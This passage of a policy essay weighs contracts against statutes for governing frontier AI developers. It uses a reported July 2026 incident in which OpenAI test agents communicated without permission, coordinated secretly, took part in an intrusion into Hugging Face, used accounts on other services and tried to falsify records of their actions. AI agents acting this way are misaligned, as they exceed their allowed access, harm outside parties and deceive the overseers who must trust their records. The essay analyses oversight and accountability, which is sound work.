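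| OpenAI's cloud suppliers | Terms unknown | Terms unknown; standard cloud terms allow suspension after an attack | Terms unknown |
| OpenAI's customers | Depends on each contract | Probably none, beyond ceasing to use the service | Little without a loss of their own |
| Hugging Face | No known contractual right | On its own systems | Possibly, through the courts |
| Hugging Face's users | From Hugging Face, if the intrusion affected their data | None | Uncertain, and harder to obtain from OpenAI |

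Investors and suppliers may have had useful rights they have never disclosed. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the consultation rights found by the Federal Trade Commission's staff covered a security failure during an internal test. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can veto safety-related decisions, but it could not have used that power on a problem nobody had told it about. OpenAI (2026) said the committee was briefed regularly after the discovery.

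An ordinary notice clause would probably not have warned anyone sooner. The General Services Administration's new clause, which came into force months later, sets a 72-hour notice deadline that runs from the discovery of an incident. OpenAI discovered the incident on 19 or 20 July and told the public by 21 July, so it would have met that deadline. The clause also applies only when an incident may affect government data, and OpenAI says the July events affected no customer data.

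The best opportunity for a warning was in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. A contract could have required OpenAI to report any test in which a model reached the internet without permission, even if no one was harmed. That requirement would have covered what the team saw, provided that the team recorded it and somebody checked the record. An outside engineer might then have asked why the tests were continuing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

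Hugging Face was a supplier to OpenAI. It might claim that OpenAI broke Hugging Face's terms of service, or sue for negligence or unauthorised access. OpenAI has described its help as technical, including a joint investigation and access to models for strengthening Hugging Face's defences. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI also paid for the damage.

A Hugging Face user who suffered a loss could most easily bring a contract claim against Hugging Face, which was also a victim. KQED reported after OpenAI's disclosure that it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken customer or partner data, and OpenAI later said that its agents had obtained limited private data. The agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of those services directly, but its announcement didn't identify any contract that required it to.

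### An explanation on the developer's terms

OpenAI did explain a great deal. It invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of access. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned, and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

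OpenAI set the dates the reviewers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. METR says OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

METR also worried that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It admits this concern influenced decisions about drafting and redaction, but stands by its conclusions. Even expert investigators struggled with the volume of evidence, and they relied heavily on AI agents they described as often unreliable. Their report gave the public far more detail than a press release would have, but METR had no power to penalise OpenAI or make it change anything.

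People with powers under public law then began to act. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Members of a Senate subcommittee also demanded answers from Altman. California sued in November and also blamed poor monitoring (News Made Clear, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach*). None of these steps required a contract with OpenAI.

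### Repairs and what they would cost

| Gap | Possible repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secret terms | Publish safety clauses, with sensitive details in a confidential annex | Rivals see what each party accepted, and attackers may learn about weaknesses |
| Outsiders can't sue | Let a named organisation enforce the terms for them | More disputes, and a higher price for the developer's signature |
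| The stronger party interprets | Give an arbitrator a few days to decide | A justified emergency suspension may end too early |
| Private changes and waivers | File them with a public body before they take effect | Slower corrections, and staff to read the filings |
| No consultation | Invite public comment on standard clauses | Months of delay, with industry best placed to comment |
| Buyers lack expertise | Accredit outside assessors | Fees, scarce specialists and more people with access to unreleased models |
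| Developers outside the contract | Pass a statute that sets minimum terms | Political delay, and rules that may age badly |

Tillipman suggests how the government could be open about its standards without helping developers cheat. The government's testers at CAISI would publish the standard and the method, while the National Security Agency would put secret threat information in a classified annex. For example, the public part could cap a model's success rate at breaking into a well-defended network, and the annex could describe the network. A developer could then challenge a result without seeing the test.

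One proposal would let accredited private assessors do much of the testing, partly to reduce the security risk of a single institution holding every unreleased model. However, each additional laboratory is another place from which someone could steal a model. Congress would also have to provide the money and legal authority that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lacks for its role in the proposal.

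Another difficulty is that a developer that pays its assessor can punish criticism by ending the contract. To prevent this, Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to contribute to a common fund, from which an independent body would pay the assessors. But the assessors would still need the developer's cooperation to understand what they saw, and many would have worked for a developer or would hope to. METR's experience at OpenAI shows that an assessor that refuses payment can still worry about being invited back.

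According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies log incidents of agent misbehaviour and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. Sending the log to a public body would help officials spot a problem that several companies had each dismissed as minor. But a company that expects a penalty for every entry has a reason not to look hard for incidents. The law could weaken that incentive by punishing missing or false records more severely than a promptly reported accident.

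Giving enforceable rights to everyone a model might harm could produce millions of claimants. The Bangladesh Accord avoided this by letting unions take brands to arbitration on workers' behalf. An AI contract could similarly name a consumer or civil-liberties organisation and let it seek an order to halt a release. The developer would probably want something in return, such as a lower interest rate. No organisation represents everyone at risk from AI as directly as a union represents factory workers, so choosing one would also require a public process.

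### Reforms that start with buyers or developers

Kim and Kesari propose that state governments adopt standard clauses on matters such as data, bias testing and notice of breaches. Suppliers would also have to complete a fact sheet on each system's training data, performance and known limits before winning or renewing a contract. Kim and Kesari summarise the renewal rule as "no test, no renewal". States would review high-risk purchases more closely than low-risk ones, as the city of San José does.

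They expect the cost to be low, because San José's privacy office does this work without its own budget line and many states could share one set of clauses. That may be optimistic for states that lack people who can assess AI. The reforms could have helped the people Michigan accused of fraud, since an early audit might have exposed the false accusations. The reforms would have done much less about the July intrusion, because a fact sheet for a chatbot doesn't cover an experimental model that the supplier never intends to sell.

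Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three steps: publication, contract and law. In the first, the developer would name the people who can stop a test or release, and publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. In the July case, this might have identified someone the team could have told about what it saw in late May.

The contract would give an independent supervisor power to halt certain activities, including the operation of agents outside a test environment. It would allow a fast appeal and require a published reason whenever someone overrode the supervisor. To protect the first company to sign, the power to halt would take effect only after an agreed number of developers had joined. Any developer could therefore delay it by waiting for others to join first. According to the proposal itself, a contract would bind only willing companies, and lasting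 oversight needs a law.

The paper supports this sequence with 50 older mechanisms. According to its authors, almost all of them began as one rule adopted by one party. For example, New York banks examined one another before the United States had a central bank. But the authors chose the examples, and people are less likely to remember voluntary rules that led nowhere. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

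### An industry body under public supervision

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an AI version of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. A new federal agency would supervise it, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. Congress would require every frontier developer to join the industry body, probably the Frontier Model Forum. The body would write safety rules, inspect its members and suspend models that broke the rules, but the agency could overrule it.

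Compulsory membership would bind developers that would otherwise refuse to sign. Public comment would let outsiders object, and industry fees would pay for specialists whom a government department might struggle to hire. A statute could also protect members from antitrust claims when they agree on safety rules.

Capture is a clear risk, since perhaps a dozen powerful companies would fund the body and sit on its board. Thomas proposes adding independent directors and argues that companies already influence policy through private lobbying. FINRA's history is partly reassuring because safeguards were added, and partly worrying because they came only after scandals. Regulators required more public members on its predecessor's board after a price-quoting scandal in 1994, and FINRA set up a whistleblower office after Bernard Madoff's fraud.

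Frazier (2026) argues in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that the Constitution bars Congress from giving a private body coercive power unless a public official stays in charge. In a case about a brokerage's expulsion, the D.C. Circuit thought FINRA probably couldn't expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. More government review would make a private AI body more accountable, but it would also remove some of the speed that justified creating it.

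Frazier prefers several specialised private bodies, each under an existing agency. One might test for cyber risks and another for biological risks, while only the government could fine a developer or block a model. This would leave the most serious decisions to the government, but developers might look for the most lenient body. Some dangers would also be hard to assign to a single body. For example, the agents in the July incident attacked computers, which is a cyber risk, but they also coordinated secretly and tried to falsify records of their actions.

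Either plan would need rules for internal testing. In Thomas's main example, the body blocks the release of a model that scores too high on a biological-risk test. That rule would not have applied to the OpenAI prototype that led the July attack, because the prototype had not been released.

### Statutes fail too

Anyone who prefers contracts can reply that legislation has many of the same faults. Legislatures act slowly, companies lobby them, and regulators don't always enforce the laws they pass. The July intrusion supports this reply. California already had a frontier AI law, but a state emergency official said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report, according to Mission Local. The research group LawAI thinks it is far from clear whether the attack met the definitions in California's, New York's or Illinois's reporting laws.

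California's law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It sets no standard for the safety disclosures it requires, according to an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers can therefore set much of the standard they must meet. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported.

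Strong powers don't guarantee enforcement either. Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023 although the Swiss regulator had broad authority over it and had raised concerns for years (Rosenbacke et al.). Companies' influence over the rules is harder to measure. OpenAI opposed California's law before it passed, but after the July attack it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI may have learned from the incident, but it can also gain from helping to write the next version.

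| Criterion | Contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Those who sign | Every developer within its scope and territory |
| Who can read the rules | Often only the parties | Everyone, unless officials keep the tests secret |
| Who can enforce them | The parties | Public officials, and sometimes people harmed |
| How quickly they can change | Days, if both parties agree | Months or years, unless a regulator can update details |
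| How they weaken | Private amendment or waiver | Repeal, narrow definitions or inactive officials |
| Who may be captured | A lender or supplier that profits from the developer | Legislators and regulators whom companies lobby |
| What outsiders can claim | Usually nothing | Whatever the legislature or courts allow |

Outsiders can discover and challenge a statute's failures more easily than a contract's. The gap in California's reporting rule became public 20 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, because an official had to answer questions at a hearing. Any citizen could read the rule's definition and ask a legislator to change it. A bank that waived a reporting duty in a loan would not face a hearing. Legislators may still leave the definition as it is. On 4 September, three legislators from California, New York and Illinois asked companies to form a voluntary safety pact, according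 to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

A statute could use the speed of contracts by setting minimum terms and letting the parties add technical detail. It might require these terms in any large financing or supply agreement with a frontier developer:

> The developer will record every test in which a model reaches a network without permission and report it to a named public body within 72 hours, even if nobody is harmed. No change or waiver of a safety term will take effect until the parties have filed it with that body. An organisation chosen through a public process may ask an arbitrator to enforce these terms.

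The first term would have applied to what OpenAI's team saw in late May. It would also produce many reports about minor events, so officials would need enough expert staff to recognise the serious ones. The second would slow urgent changes unless the law exempted changes that made terms stricter. A developer abroad could avoid all three if its money, chips and customers were all outside the law's reach.

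Congress would also have to decide whether states could impose stricter requirements. If it set a weak national minimum and overrode state law, people could have less protection than California law gives them now.
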